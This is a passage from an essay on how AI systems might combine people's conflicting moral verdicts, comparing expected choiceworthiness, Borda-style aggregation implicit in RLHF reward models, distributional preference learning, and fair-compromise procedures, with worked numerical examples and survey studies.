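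| Maximin | Truth | Abolition |
| Trimming 10% from each end | Lie | Slavery |
| Trimming 5% from each end | Lie | Abolition |
| Median | Lie | Slavery |
| Equal variance over the two options | Lie | Slavery |
| Equal variance over 100 cases | Lie | Abolition |
| Parliament, one vote without bargaining | Lie | Slavery |

Trimming 5% and equalizing variance over 100 cases both let a substantial minority win on a grave matter without giving one rater control, so a rule can keep some sensitivity to stakes and still avoid the most extreme fanaticism. But both methods limit how much stakes can count, so a small enough minority loses even if it is right about an enormous wrong.

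Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead which suggests that some such drawback is unavoidable. Beckstead proved that every way of handling uncertainty about facts is reckless, timid or circular. A reckless rule lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine the choice, a timid rule refuses to give up a little probability for a far larger gain, and a circular rule can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The rules here handle moral uncertainty, but they fit the same pattern. MEC is reckless, trimming and medians are timid, and the parliament can be circular. An upper limit on choiceworthiness is also timid, and MacAskill and colleagues warn that it leads to bizarre recommendations near the limit.

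Some timidity seems the better choice for an AI that takes its stakes from a survey, because an extreme rating might be an exaggeration, a typing error or a guess at something the rater doesn't think can be quantified. Recklessness is much easier to defend when a careful person has thought about a view and found it unlikely but extremely serious if true.

Even the best limit doesn't separate minorities that deserve to win from those that don't. Suppose the survey about slavery had included only one abolitionist, who considered it worse by 1,000 units. The numbers would be identical to those in the lie example, so every rule in the table would treat the abolitionist the same as the lone honesty rater. To treat them differently, the AI would need to consider the reasons they gave, which none of these rules does.

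## Do current training methods already combine verdicts as if they were credences?

Developers of language models already have to combine the judgments of many people who disagree. In the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare possible responses and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This gives each moral view a weight equal to its share of raters, as the proposal does, though RLHF wasn't meant as a way of handling moral uncertainty. It mostly leaves out how much the raters think is at stake.

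### Fitting a reward model

Raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer pools their picks and fits a reward model, a program that gives each response a single score, u. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that a rater picks response a over response b with probability

exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring response wins more often as the gap grows. The developer finds the scores that make the recorded picks most likely, then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

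If 60 raters pick the lie to the grieving daughter and 40 pick the truth, the best fit is

u(lie) − u(truth) = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41

The lie has the higher score, so a model that maximizes the score tells the lie. With the same shares and stakes of 1 and 5, MEC recommends the truth. A rater who thinks the lie is worse by 5 units makes the same pick as one who thinks it is worse by 5,000, so the reward model gets the same data from both.

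In practice, developers also penalize the language model for moving too far from its starting point. In the standard version, training multiplies the model's odds of lying by 1.5 to the power 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. A model that started with even odds lies 60% of the time if λ is 1, and 98% of the time if λ is 0.1. So λ, a technical setting, determines whether the model copies the split or follows the majority, but no value of λ makes this model tell the truth more often than it lies.

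### Why this is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted in this way ranks responses by their Borda count. They define a response's Borda count as the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

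The proof relies on the fact that, in the best fit, each response's predicted win rates against all the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates among raters. Otherwise the developer could improve the fit by raising or lowering that response's score. Responses with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so they must also win more often among raters.

With two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote, but a third response can change the result. Suppose the developer adds a blunt version of the truth, which blames the daughter for waiting. Everyone prefers the gentle truth to the blunt one, but the honesty raters prefer even the blunt truth to a lie.

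| Response | Place for 60 comfort raters | Place for 40 honesty raters | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 1st | 3rd | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Gentle truth | 2nd | 1st | 40 + 100 = 140 |
| Blunt truth | 3rd | 2nd | 40 + 0 = 40 |

The gentle truth now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind and 60 raters prefer the lie to both alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which five people choose a favorite color, and calls the result counterintuitive.

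A morally uncertain person could reach the same answer. For views that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend scoring each option as Bogosian does, by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and weighting the scores by credence. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the lie scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 and the gentle truth scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. When raters have consistent rankings, this method always orders the options the same way as counting wins. In this sense, RLHF combines verdicts as if they were credences, but it treats every moral view as if it only ranked options.

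The truth won because the developer happened to include a second, worse version of it, not because the honesty raters care more. Suppose the extra response had instead been a clumsy lie that everyone considered worse than the original lie, but that the comfort raters still preferred to the truth. The original lie would then have won 160 comparisons and the truth only 80. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every training objective of this kind implicitly defines a collective decision rule, even if the developer hasn't thought about voting.

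### What happens to the stakes?

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how information about stakes gets lost, using the example of an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company behind it asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students may not learn how they could afford college.

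Suppose the information annoys 80 of 100 users, who each lose 1 unit from it, while the other 20 each gain 50. Including it is better on average by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units, but the reward model scores leaving it out higher because 80 of the 100 users preferred that. These users needn't disagree about morality. If the company had asked whether the assistant should tell poor students about financial aid, nearly all of them might have said yes.

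The Borda count can also rank options differently from both majority vote and the average. In an example from the paper's proofs, 60% of people value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value option B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values option C at 2. A has the highest average (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C) and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, which gives B more wins in total than A, so the reward model ranks B first.

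No algorithm could always recover the stakes from such data. Suppose half the raters consider the lie better by 3 units and half consider it worse by 1. The average favors the lie by 1 unit. Now suppose half consider it better by 1 and half consider it worse by 3, so the average favors the truth by 1 unit. Both populations split 50–50, so even unlimited comparisons wouldn't show which population they came from.

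This argument assumes that each rater always picks the response they think is better. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that raters are noisy, and more likely to pick the worse response when they see little difference between the two. Noise then carries some information about stakes. If a rater's own choices follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula with the stakes as scores, each comfort rater picks the lie 73% of the time and each honesty rater picks it only 0.7% of the time. The lie's share is

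0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.44

so the reward model favors the truth. A population in which 60% hold the comfort view no longer produces a 60–40 split, because those raters waver and the honesty raters don't.

The kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues provide some evidence for this kind of noise, since people wavered more between patients they valued about equally. But a rater can also be completely steady about a small matter, and then the noise carries no information about how much it matters to them. Even on the noisy model, no rater can count for more than one vote. If 90 raters consider keeping slavery better by 1 unit and 10 abolitionists consider it worse by 50, keeping slavery would still win 66% of the comparisons.

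Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average a training method achieves. They scale utilities from 0 to 1 and use β for how reliably raters pick the response they value more. If each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. When β is 10, this means that for every method there is some population for which it achieves at most about a fifth of the best possible average. RLHF's distortion is higher, at least about β, and can grow exponentially with β when the developer limits how far the model may move from its starting point.

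An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion to about β/2 even with that limit. It looks for a mix of responses that does at least as well as any other mix in head-to-head comparisons. Its guarantee about the average in the worst case is better, but that doesn't give the AI a reason to be careful here. If the 60 and 40 raters always choose consistently, the method picks the lie every time, because the lie beats both versions of the truth.

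### Raters who vote tactically

Under MEC, raters can gain influence by exaggerating their stakes. RLHF doesn't ask raters for their stakes, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that they may still gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under any Borda count.

In the example with three responses, suppose that 21 of the comfort raters falsely claim to prefer the blunt truth to the gentle truth. The gentle truth drops from 140 wins to 119, the lie stays at 120, and the reward model now scores the lie highest. If all 60 did this, the blunt truth would have 100 wins and the gentle truth only 80, so the reward model would score blaming a grieving woman above answering her kindly, though no rater believes that is better. This tactic doesn't work with only two responses, because misreporting would mean voting for the response one likes less.

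*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, a learning method that is approximately strategyproof, meaning that raters gain little by misreporting. But the paper concentrates on random dictatorship, a rule that picks one rater at random and does what that rater wants. Raters gain nothing by misreporting under this rule, because whoever is picked gets exactly what they asked for. However, an AI that followed it would tell the lie 60% of the time.

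### Is the Borda count a good rule for moral doubt?

If the Borda count were the right rule for moral uncertainty, it wouldn't matter much that RLHF adopted it by accident. MacAskill and colleagues defend it, but only for views that rank options without specifying how much better one is than another. One of their examples is Julia, a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people. Her options and credences are as follows.

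| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

Conviction is the option most likely to be best, but Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best. The Borda rule gives the retrial 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so it selects the retrial, which is acceptable on every view.

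The main rivals to the Borda rule are Condorcet methods, which choose the option that beats every other one head to head whenever one exists. These would also choose the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because becoming more confident in a view can lead to a choice that the view ranks lower. In their example, a military commander has a credence of 1/16 in a strict view against killing civilians and engineers, and a common Condorcet method chooses arming her soldiers heavily. When new arguments raise this credence to 1/4, the method instead chooses bombing an ammunition factory, which the strict view ranks lower. This can't happen under the Borda rule, because if one option is already ahead of another, more credence in a view that prefers it can't put it behind.

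One of Tarsney's two objections to the Borda rule is that it doesn't really respect views that only rank options, because it turns their rankings into numbers. The rule counts each place in a ranking as one point, so in a Kantian's ranking, the step from the gentle truth to the blunt truth counts as much as the step from the blunt truth to a lie. Nothing in the Kantian view justifies this.

Tarsney's other objection is to how MacAskill counts options. Dividing one option into several can change the winner, as the two versions of the truth showed, so MacAskill weights the options, and dividing one also divides its weight. Tarsney doubts that any natural way of choosing the weights would keep the result from depending on irrelevant details of the situation. He prefers a Condorcet method that keeps every option that no other option defeats in a particularly strong sense. In the example, it would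 choose the lie with or without the blunt truth. He argues that this method mostly escapes MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods.

The choice of weights matters in RLHF. If the developer draws pairs of responses at random, each response's weight is how often it comes up for comparison. In the example, the gentle truth beats the lie only if the blunt truth makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. That fraction usually depends on what the untrained model tends to write, and nobody would choose to use it to decide whether to deceive someone.

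Some researchers recommend using Borda voting deliberately. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines it as a way for AI systems to follow the moral beliefs of a society whose members have different values. This would be reasonable if raters could only rank options. But if they can also report how much is at stake, MacAskill and colleagues' reasoning supports using MEC, provided the designer can compare those reports.

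### Methods that keep the disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives the lie one score, which hides the fact that raters disagree about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of scores. In one version, it learns an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and predicts that a beats b with probability

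Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, it learns a probability for each of ten possible scores.

They tested the method on a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Half of the comparisons were labeled for which response was more helpful, and the other half for which was less harmful. The reward model wasn't shown which instruction the labels followed. To keep the prompts from revealing it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data under the opposite instruction. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response.

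An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful response to 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. The ten-score version did so for 32.1% when the researchers compared average scores, but for only 13.4% when they compared the lowest 1% of each response's range. Comparing the low ends helps because harmful responses score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so their ranges are wide. The ten-score version picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, close to the ordinary model's 68.2%.

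However, the researchers created this disagreement by mixing two instructions. People's disagreement about right and wrong may not follow such a convenient pattern, because the true answer is as controversial as the false one. An AI that judges responses by the lowest 1% of scores is also close to maximin, so a small minority with a very low opinion of a response could block it. And when there are only two responses, the first version of the method can estimate only the fraction inside Φ, which is about 0.25 for a 60–40 split. A difference of 0.25 in the averages with a combined spread of 1 fits the data exactly as well as a difference of 25 with a spread of 100, so the method can detect that raters disagree but can't recover how much they think is at stake.

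A simpler approach is to train on the full distribution of labels. The developer gives the model the target "60% lie, 40% truth" instead of the majority verdict. If q is the model's predicted share for the lie, the usual penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q is 0.6. Training on the majority verdict would push q towards 1.

### Predicting, sampling and choosing

An AI that has learned the 60–40 split can use it in three ways. It can predict people's verdicts, for example by telling a researcher that 60% of people would accept the lie. It can sample from those verdicts, giving each answer as often as people do, so that 60 of every 100 grieving daughters hear the lie. Or it can use the split to choose one act, which under MEC means telling all of them the truth.

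The proposal recommends choosing, not sampling or predicting. Sampling is worse by the proposal's own standard because its expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × (−1.4) = −0.84, compared with 0 for always telling the truth. It also treats people differently for no reason that any of them could accept. Prediction is a useful first step, but the AI still needs information about the stakes and a decision rule.

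Researchers often measure how well a model matches people by comparing how often the model and people give each answer. An AI that follows the proposal would do badly on this test. It would never tell the lie, so its answers would differ from the raters' by 60 percentage points. An AI that answered at random in the same proportions as the raters would get a perfect score.

### How closely do models match people?

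Russo and colleagues asked ten language models about each dilemma in their Reddit dataset, once for every human verdict on it. They compared the share of people who found the behavior acceptable with the share of model answers that did. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Drawing answers from a mixture of all the models reduced it to 22. The models matched people well when people agreed, but when people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models. On many dilemmas, even the best models gave the same verdict nearly every time.

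The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. The researchers therefore gave the models sets of values drawn at random, in proportion to how often people mentioned them when discussing similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas.

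In the most divisive cases, where the larger side has between 50 and 60% of the verdicts, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. But an AI that ignored the dilemma and answered "acceptable" exactly half the time would also be off by only about 5 points on average in these cases, so the improvement on the full dataset is better evidence that the method works. The models were from an earlier generation, such as GPT-4o mini and o3-mini.

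The poor match may partly reflect how researchers question the models. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They compared two ways of using models such as GPT-5 to estimate the spread of ratings. They either asked for the model's own rating 500 times, or asked it directly what share of people would choose each rating or how widely the ratings would vary. Asking directly generally worked better, both here and in a second test using survey data on family values from 32 countries. So a model can estimate how much people disagree even if it always gives the same verdict itself.

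GPT-5 also reported less confidence in its ratings where people disagreed more (a correlation of −0.44). This looks a little like what the proposal recommends, but GPT-5's confidence was almost unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (−0.02). Predicting individuals was harder, and when the researchers gave the model Llama 3.3 a person's age, sex, religion and other details, the correlation between its answers and that person's was only 0.28.

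Other studies find that models are too decisive. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models can seem to agree with people on clear cases of who should receive a kidney but diverge sharply on contested ones. In *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026), Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues gave trolley problems to 32 openly available models and found that confidence varied more between models than between moral considerations. When they randomly switched off parts of each network as it answered, the models became less certain and their decisions moved significantly closer to people's.

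Most of the added uncertainty came from disagreement between the altered versions of a model, while each version stayed about as confident as the original. That disagreement may improve the match with human verdicts, but random damage to a network isn't a moral reason for doubt, and it gives the model no information about what is at stake.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open factual ones, and to spread its confidence over different ethical views instead of adopting one framework. This is close to moral uncertainty as philosophers understand it, but Anthropic doesn't ask Claude to set its credences by counting how many people hold each view, or to apply MEC.

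In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views on a topic fairly when there are several. This guidance mainly covers what a model should tell people about a disagreement, and much less what it should do when it has to act on one side.

Anthropic's constitution covers a case very similar to the daughter's. If someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently, Claude can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that their grief reflects how much they cared. It shouldn't deceive them, because Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies. The company chose this rule itself, and a survey in which 60% of people preferred the lie wouldn't change it. For moral questions on which human traditions disagree, Anthropic asks Claude to emphasize cooperation, compromise and terms a wide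 range of people could accept.

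## Should an AI hedge between moral views or seek a fair compromise between people?

When Anthropic asks Claude to look for terms that a wide range of people could accept, it is asking for a compromise rather than a hedge. An AI that hedges wants to avoid doing something seriously wrong, and it cares what people think because they might be right. The aim of a compromise is to treat people fairly, so an AI seeking one would care what they think even if it knew that some of them were wrong.

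The same shares can be used for either aim, so it is easy to switch between the two without noticing. Szabo and Modgil describe work on moral uncertainty as offering ways to combine moral views "fairly and democratically". They then cut the weight of a popular theory when their firefighting robot lacks the computing power to apply it. That makes sense if the weight measures how far to trust the theory's advice, but if the weight is a vote, utilitarians lose votes because of the robot's limited computing power.

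### Three responses to disagreement

Robinson sorts responses to moral disagreement into moral, compromise and epistemic solutions. Her example is Emma and Fred, who disagree about whether they should stop taking holidays and give the money to charity. Emma thinks they have a strong obligation to help people in need, and Fred thinks there is no such obligation. Both would like to keep travelling, but only if it is permissible, so their disagreement isn't simply a difference in taste.

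A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores who believes what. The designer might pick the theory that seems true, look for principles that everyone already accepts, such as human rights, or ask what people would accept under idealized conditions. The best-known example of such conditions is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people don't know their own moral beliefs or place in society. Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest of the three. A designer who picks a theory may pick the wrong one, and people's actual agreement is limited. People can also dispute what they would agree to behind the veil, and why it should bind them. Self-interested people behind it might choose self-driving cars that minimize total harm, even if most real people want cars that favor their passengers.

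A compromise solution uses a procedure, such as a vote, to reach a fair decision from people's views. An epistemic solution treats the same views as evidence about what is right. The proposal is an epistemic solution. If an AI gave Emma's and Fred's views a credence of 0.5 each and thought that neglecting a real obligation would be much worse than giving money away needlessly, then under MEC they should donate.

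Robinson finds no decisive practical reason to prefer compromise to hedging. Compromise is meant to produce decisions people can accept, but no voting method guarantees acceptance, and people might equally accept a hedging AI that gave each of them an equal say. Both approaches base the AI's decisions on views people hold, which makes wildly unpopular decisions less likely. They can also lead to the same behavior. For example, someone who values both health and taste will choose meals that do well on both, and so will someone who thinks only one of them matters but isn't sure which.

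### Seat belts and moral risk

An AI can have reason to seek a fair compromise even when disagreement gives it reason for moral doubt. In Robinson's seat-belt case, some people think a rule requiring seat belts is morally required because it saves lives, and others find it repugnant because it restricts freedom. An AI might become unsure who is right about the rule and still be certain that a fair procedure is the right way to settle the matter.

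People may also disagree about which method to use. Robinson describes an AI that treats this disagreement as evidence, applies MEC to the possible methods, and concludes that it should use a social choice method, which combines people's views much as a vote does. After hedging between methods in this way, the AI combines people's views on seat belts into a compromise, perhaps a small fine for not wearing one. But it needed some method to make the first choice, and its designer could have told it to start with a vote instead of MEC.

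Robinson suggests choosing the approach with the least moral risk, by which she means the chance of making a moral mistake and what would be lost by making it. An option that every plausible moral theory permits carries little moral risk. Destroying the world to end all suffering would be enormously risky, because it might be the worst act possible.

She accepts that this doesn't clearly favor any of the three solutions, and that it leaves open how to identify and weigh risky design choices. The risks depend heavily on the information available. A compromise based on health-care preferences that an AI guessed from people's Amazon purchases may be riskier than an epistemic approach that draws on philosophers' views about a right to free health care. With better data on the public and worse data on the philosophers, the epistemic approach could be the riskier one. People will also judge the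 risks differently. For example, a designer who is nearly certain of utilitarianism won't think it risky to build a utilitarian AI.

To estimate moral risk, as Robinson advises, a designer needs credences in moral claims and some measure of how bad each mistake would be, which are the same inputs used for hedging. So a designer who follows this advice is already hedging when choosing how the AI will make decisions, even if the result is an AI that holds votes. Someone who thinks people are owed a fair procedure whatever the risks could reject the advice for the same reason they reject the proposal.

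### What hedging says about objections

Public reason liberalism, a demanding version of compromise in political philosophy, holds that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt (2024) ask whether moral uncertainty gives governments a reason to follow this rule.

Barrett and Schmidt offer three readings of whose uncertainty is at issue. The credences could be those of a particular person who wonders what the government should do. They could be the credences, or range of credences, that it is rational to have. Or they could belong to society as a whole, with the distribution of people's beliefs taking the place of one person's degrees of belief. This third reading is the proposal applied to a government. Barrett and Schmidt say it raises the questions of how to combine individuals'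 beliefs into collective credences and whether to include everyone, only reasonable people, or only the parties to the decision, but they leave both aside.

The answers to both questions can change the result. In the example of the unanimous doubters, counting verdicts can give a collective credence of 1 where averaging people's credences gives 0.6. In the case of the lie, if only the parties to the decision count, the 100 raters are excluded and the grieving daughter remains.

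Barrett and Schmidt illustrate how hedging and compromise can agree with a choice between four options, which two reasonable people assess as follows.

| | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Disastrous | OK | Great | Disastrous |
| Second person | Disastrous | OK | Disastrous | Great |

If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government couldn't pass any law, which both people consider a disaster. If it only has to be good enough for everyone, the government may pass only Law 1. Hedging gives the same answer when each person's view has a credence of about 0.5. With made-up scores of 10 for "great", 5 for "OK" and −50 for "disastrous", Law 1 has an expected score of 5 and Laws 2 and 3 have −20.

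The agreement depends on the credences. If p is the credence in the first person's view, Law 2 scores 10p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 5 when p is above 11/12. So if 92 of 100 people held the first view, an AI following the proposal would impose Law 2 on the eight who consider it disastrous. Under the strict public justification rule, those eight could still block it.

Barrett and Schmidt give four reasons why a government that hedges should usually respect such objections. A reasonable person who rejects a law may well be right. Public reason liberals may also be right that enforcing a law over such objections is disrespectful or authoritarian. Many moral theories require a special justification for coercion, and no plausible theory requires one for failing to coerce. Finally, if a law only has to be good enough, it fails the test only when some reasonable person thinks it is really bad.

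These reasons don't support an absolute veto, because doing nothing can also be disastrous. Suppose a tax on meat would prevent a huge amount of animal suffering, but some reasonable people reject it because they think animals have no moral status. Factory farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so Barrett and Schmidt argue that even a credence of 0.05 that factory farming is wrong makes it disastrous in expectation. The interests of future people and of people in other countries raise the same problem. They conclude that a government should give public justification substantial weight, and more weight when more people object and when they object more strongly, but may override it when the moral stakes are high.

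This is a sensible position for a government, though it shares MEC's fanaticism and so needs some limit on stakes. It also suits some AI systems better than others, because the third reason for it applies to an AI that decides who receives welfare payments, but much less to an assistant that answers a question.

### When new evidence arrives

Suppose a philosopher publishes a good new argument for the comfort view, and the AI judges that it multiplies the odds on that view by 4. An AI that hedges raises its odds from 1.5 to 6, and so its credence from 0.6 to about 0.86. That is above the 5/6 threshold, so it switches from telling the daughter the truth to lying to her, even if no rater has read the argument. An AI that seeks a compromise has no reason to change anyone's weight yet. It should show people the argument and ask them again.

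Suppose 50 people who hold the honesty view move to the town the AI serves. Their arrival changes what would be fair to the residents, so an AI that seeks a compromise should respond at once. An AI that hedges has learned almost nothing about lying, because it already knew that many people in the world hold that view.

An AI that sets its credences equal to the shares would ignore the argument and respond to the move. It would therefore be treating the shares like votes, although the proposal presents them as evidence.

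### When a minority bears the cost

If 60 people disagree with 40 others about each of 100 decisions, and both sides always see the same amount at stake, MEC sides with the 60 every time. After losing 99 times, the 40 can complain that this is unfair, but not that the AI has overlooked evidence, because their losses don't make their view any more likely to be right. An AI that seeks a compromise should let them win sometimes.

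Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) build a method on this idea in *The End Justifies the Mean*. They consider an AI that repeatedly ranks things, such as recipients of donated food, by adding up weighted scores for their features. Each group of voters has its own preferred weights. A group that makes up 40% of voters should agree with at least 40% of the AI's pairwise rankings over time.

The obvious method averages the groups' weights in proportion to their shares, which amounts to MEC if each group's weights have the same overall size. If the 40 want exactly the opposite of what the 60 want, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's weights. Multiplying every weight by 0.2 doesn't change the ranking of options, so the AI always sides with the 60 against the 40.

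Baharav and colleagues average directions instead. They treat each group's weights as an arrow and choose the arrow with the smallest sum of squared angles to the groups' arrows, weighting each group by its share. Here the two groups' arrows are 180 degrees apart, so the chosen arrow is 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 from the minority's. If the items vary equally in all directions, the AI agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs and with the minority on 40%. Under the same condition, they prove that this "angular mean" gives essentially any mix of groups at least its proportional share in the long run. On three real datasets, voters were so similar that every method they tried was proportional. When they selected voters who disagreed more, the angular mean did substantially better than the ordinary average.

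In the example of exact opposites, though, an arrow 72 degrees from the majority's has to put most of its weight on features that neither group cares about. Those features decide many of the rankings, so which 40% of the rankings go the minority's way is close to random.

The measure also counts every ranking equally, however much is at stake. The ten abolitionists in the slavery example would be entitled to only a tenth of the decisions, and people would remain enslaved under the other nine tenths. An AI that hedges by MEC would favor abolition every time. So compromise is better for a minority that keeps losing ordinary disputes, but hedging is better for one that faces a grave wrong. Hedging can also protect animals or future people, who can't take part in any compromise, as long as someone gives credence to the view that they matter.

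### When a popular view is plainly mistaken

An AI that hedges should ignore a view it has excellent reason to think false, however many people hold it. This is impossible under the proposal, because the AI's credence in a view must equal the share of people who hold it. In the slavery example, 90 of the 100 people support slavery, so the AI has a credence of 0.9 that slavery is acceptable. It reaches the right decision only because the stakes are high on the abolitionists' view.

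An AI that seeks a compromise can try to persuade the 90 if it knows they are wrong, but if it fails, it must still count their views. The usual remedy is to count only reasonable people. Barrett and Schmidt suggest counting people as reasonable when their view has a significant probability of being right, but then the AI needs credences in moral views before it can compromise. Another remedy is to include everyone the decision affects. Enslaved people would then be parties to any agreement about slavery, and no law enforcing slavery could be justified to them.

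This case favors hedging only if the AI is right about which view is mistaken. An AI that is confidently wrong does less harm if it still has to win people's agreement.

### When people object to being overruled

If the 60 comfort raters complained that the AI had overruled them, an AI that hedges could reply that the honesty view might be true and that more is at stake if it is. The complaint would change the AI's decision only if it contained new evidence or if overruling people might itself be wrong. MEC can include the second possibility. If the AI has a credence of 0.2 that overruling a person's considered moral view wrongs them by 0.5 units, the expected loss is 0.1 units per person overruled. Telling the truth overrules 60 people and scores −6. Telling the lie overrules 40 and scores −1.4 − 4 = −5.4, so the AI now tells the lie.

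An AI that seeks a compromise would treat the complaint as a reason to re-examine the procedure. It could offer a hearing, an exemption or another option. It would also have to ask whether the raters are the right people to complain, since it is answering the daughter, not them. A fair procedure here would probably start by finding out what she wants to know.

The objection has force even when the AI decides well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which is about whether a system pursues the right objectives, from legitimacy, which is about who may set those objectives and whether the people living under them accept that authority. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider what would be wrong with letting experts choose an AI's values. They find it more promising to object that this would illegitimately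 coerce users than that it would give the experts illegitimate authority. But the coercion objection works only if an AI's values can coerce its users, that coercion would be illegitimate, and a democratic process could justify it where experts could not.

Fair procedures may also fail to win over the people who lose. In *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, voters who got the result they wanted rated it as more legitimate if they also thought the process was fair (an average of 10.03 versus 7.88). For losing voters, a fair process did not necessarily make up for the result. Losers may be even harder to win over in moral disputes. According to *Moral and religious convictions*, the most robustly replicated finding about moral convictions is that people hold them independently of what authorities or peers say. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* warns that treating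 an issue as moral can make compromise harder. Someone who thinks the lie is seriously wrong may not care that the AI consulted everybody before telling it.

### Which compromises do people endorse?

Standard moral dilemmas can't show whether people want a compromise, because they offer only two extreme options. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) therefore used a dilemma with options in between. Country A is certain to win a war that the rulers of country B started against the will of their civilians. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also bomb less, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants said what they felt was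 morally right in 21 versions with different numbers.

Of the 1,745 participants, 71% chose an intermediate option in at least one condition. Their answers also passed a demanding consistency test, which checks roughly whether a person's choices could all come from one stable ranking of the outcomes.

A simple version of MEC would never give these answers, except in a tie. Suppose one view counts all deaths and another counts only the civilians A kills. On each view, every extra civilian killed changes the score by a constant amount, so the weighted total also changes by a constant amount. If the first killing is an improvement, so is every later one, and the AI should kill all 4 million. If the first makes things worse, it should kill none. But these participants were balancing values in their own minds, so their answers don't show how they would settle a dispute with someone else.

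Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested compromises between groups by comparing two rules. If b₁ is the first group's share of the population and u₁ is its benefit from an option, the utilitarian rule picks the option with the highest

b₁ × u₁ + b₂ × u₂ + b₃ × u₃

The other rule is contractualist, meaning that it aims at something everyone could agree to. It picks the option with the highest Nash product,

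u₁^b₁ × u₂^b₂ × u₃^b₃

The utilitarian rule has the same form as MEC, with shares in place of credences. The Nash product also uses shares as weights, but it penalizes options that leave any group with very little.

Participants, all adults in the United States, saw three proposals from a local health department and chose the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, and another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the higher total (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651 against 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201). Other scenarios involved waiting times, travel times and years of life.

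The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants and 216 responses to scenarios where the rules disagreed. In the version without charts, 116 responses (54%) followed the Nash product and 37 (17%) followed the utilitarian sum, when guessing would have given each about a third. In each version with charts, between 145 and 165 responses followed the Nash product and between 24 and 38 followed the sum. Participants preferred the Nash product even when the only chart was designed to display totals. They also preferred it to a rule that maximizes the smallest group benefit and to sums with a penalty for inequality, wherever those rules gave a different answer.

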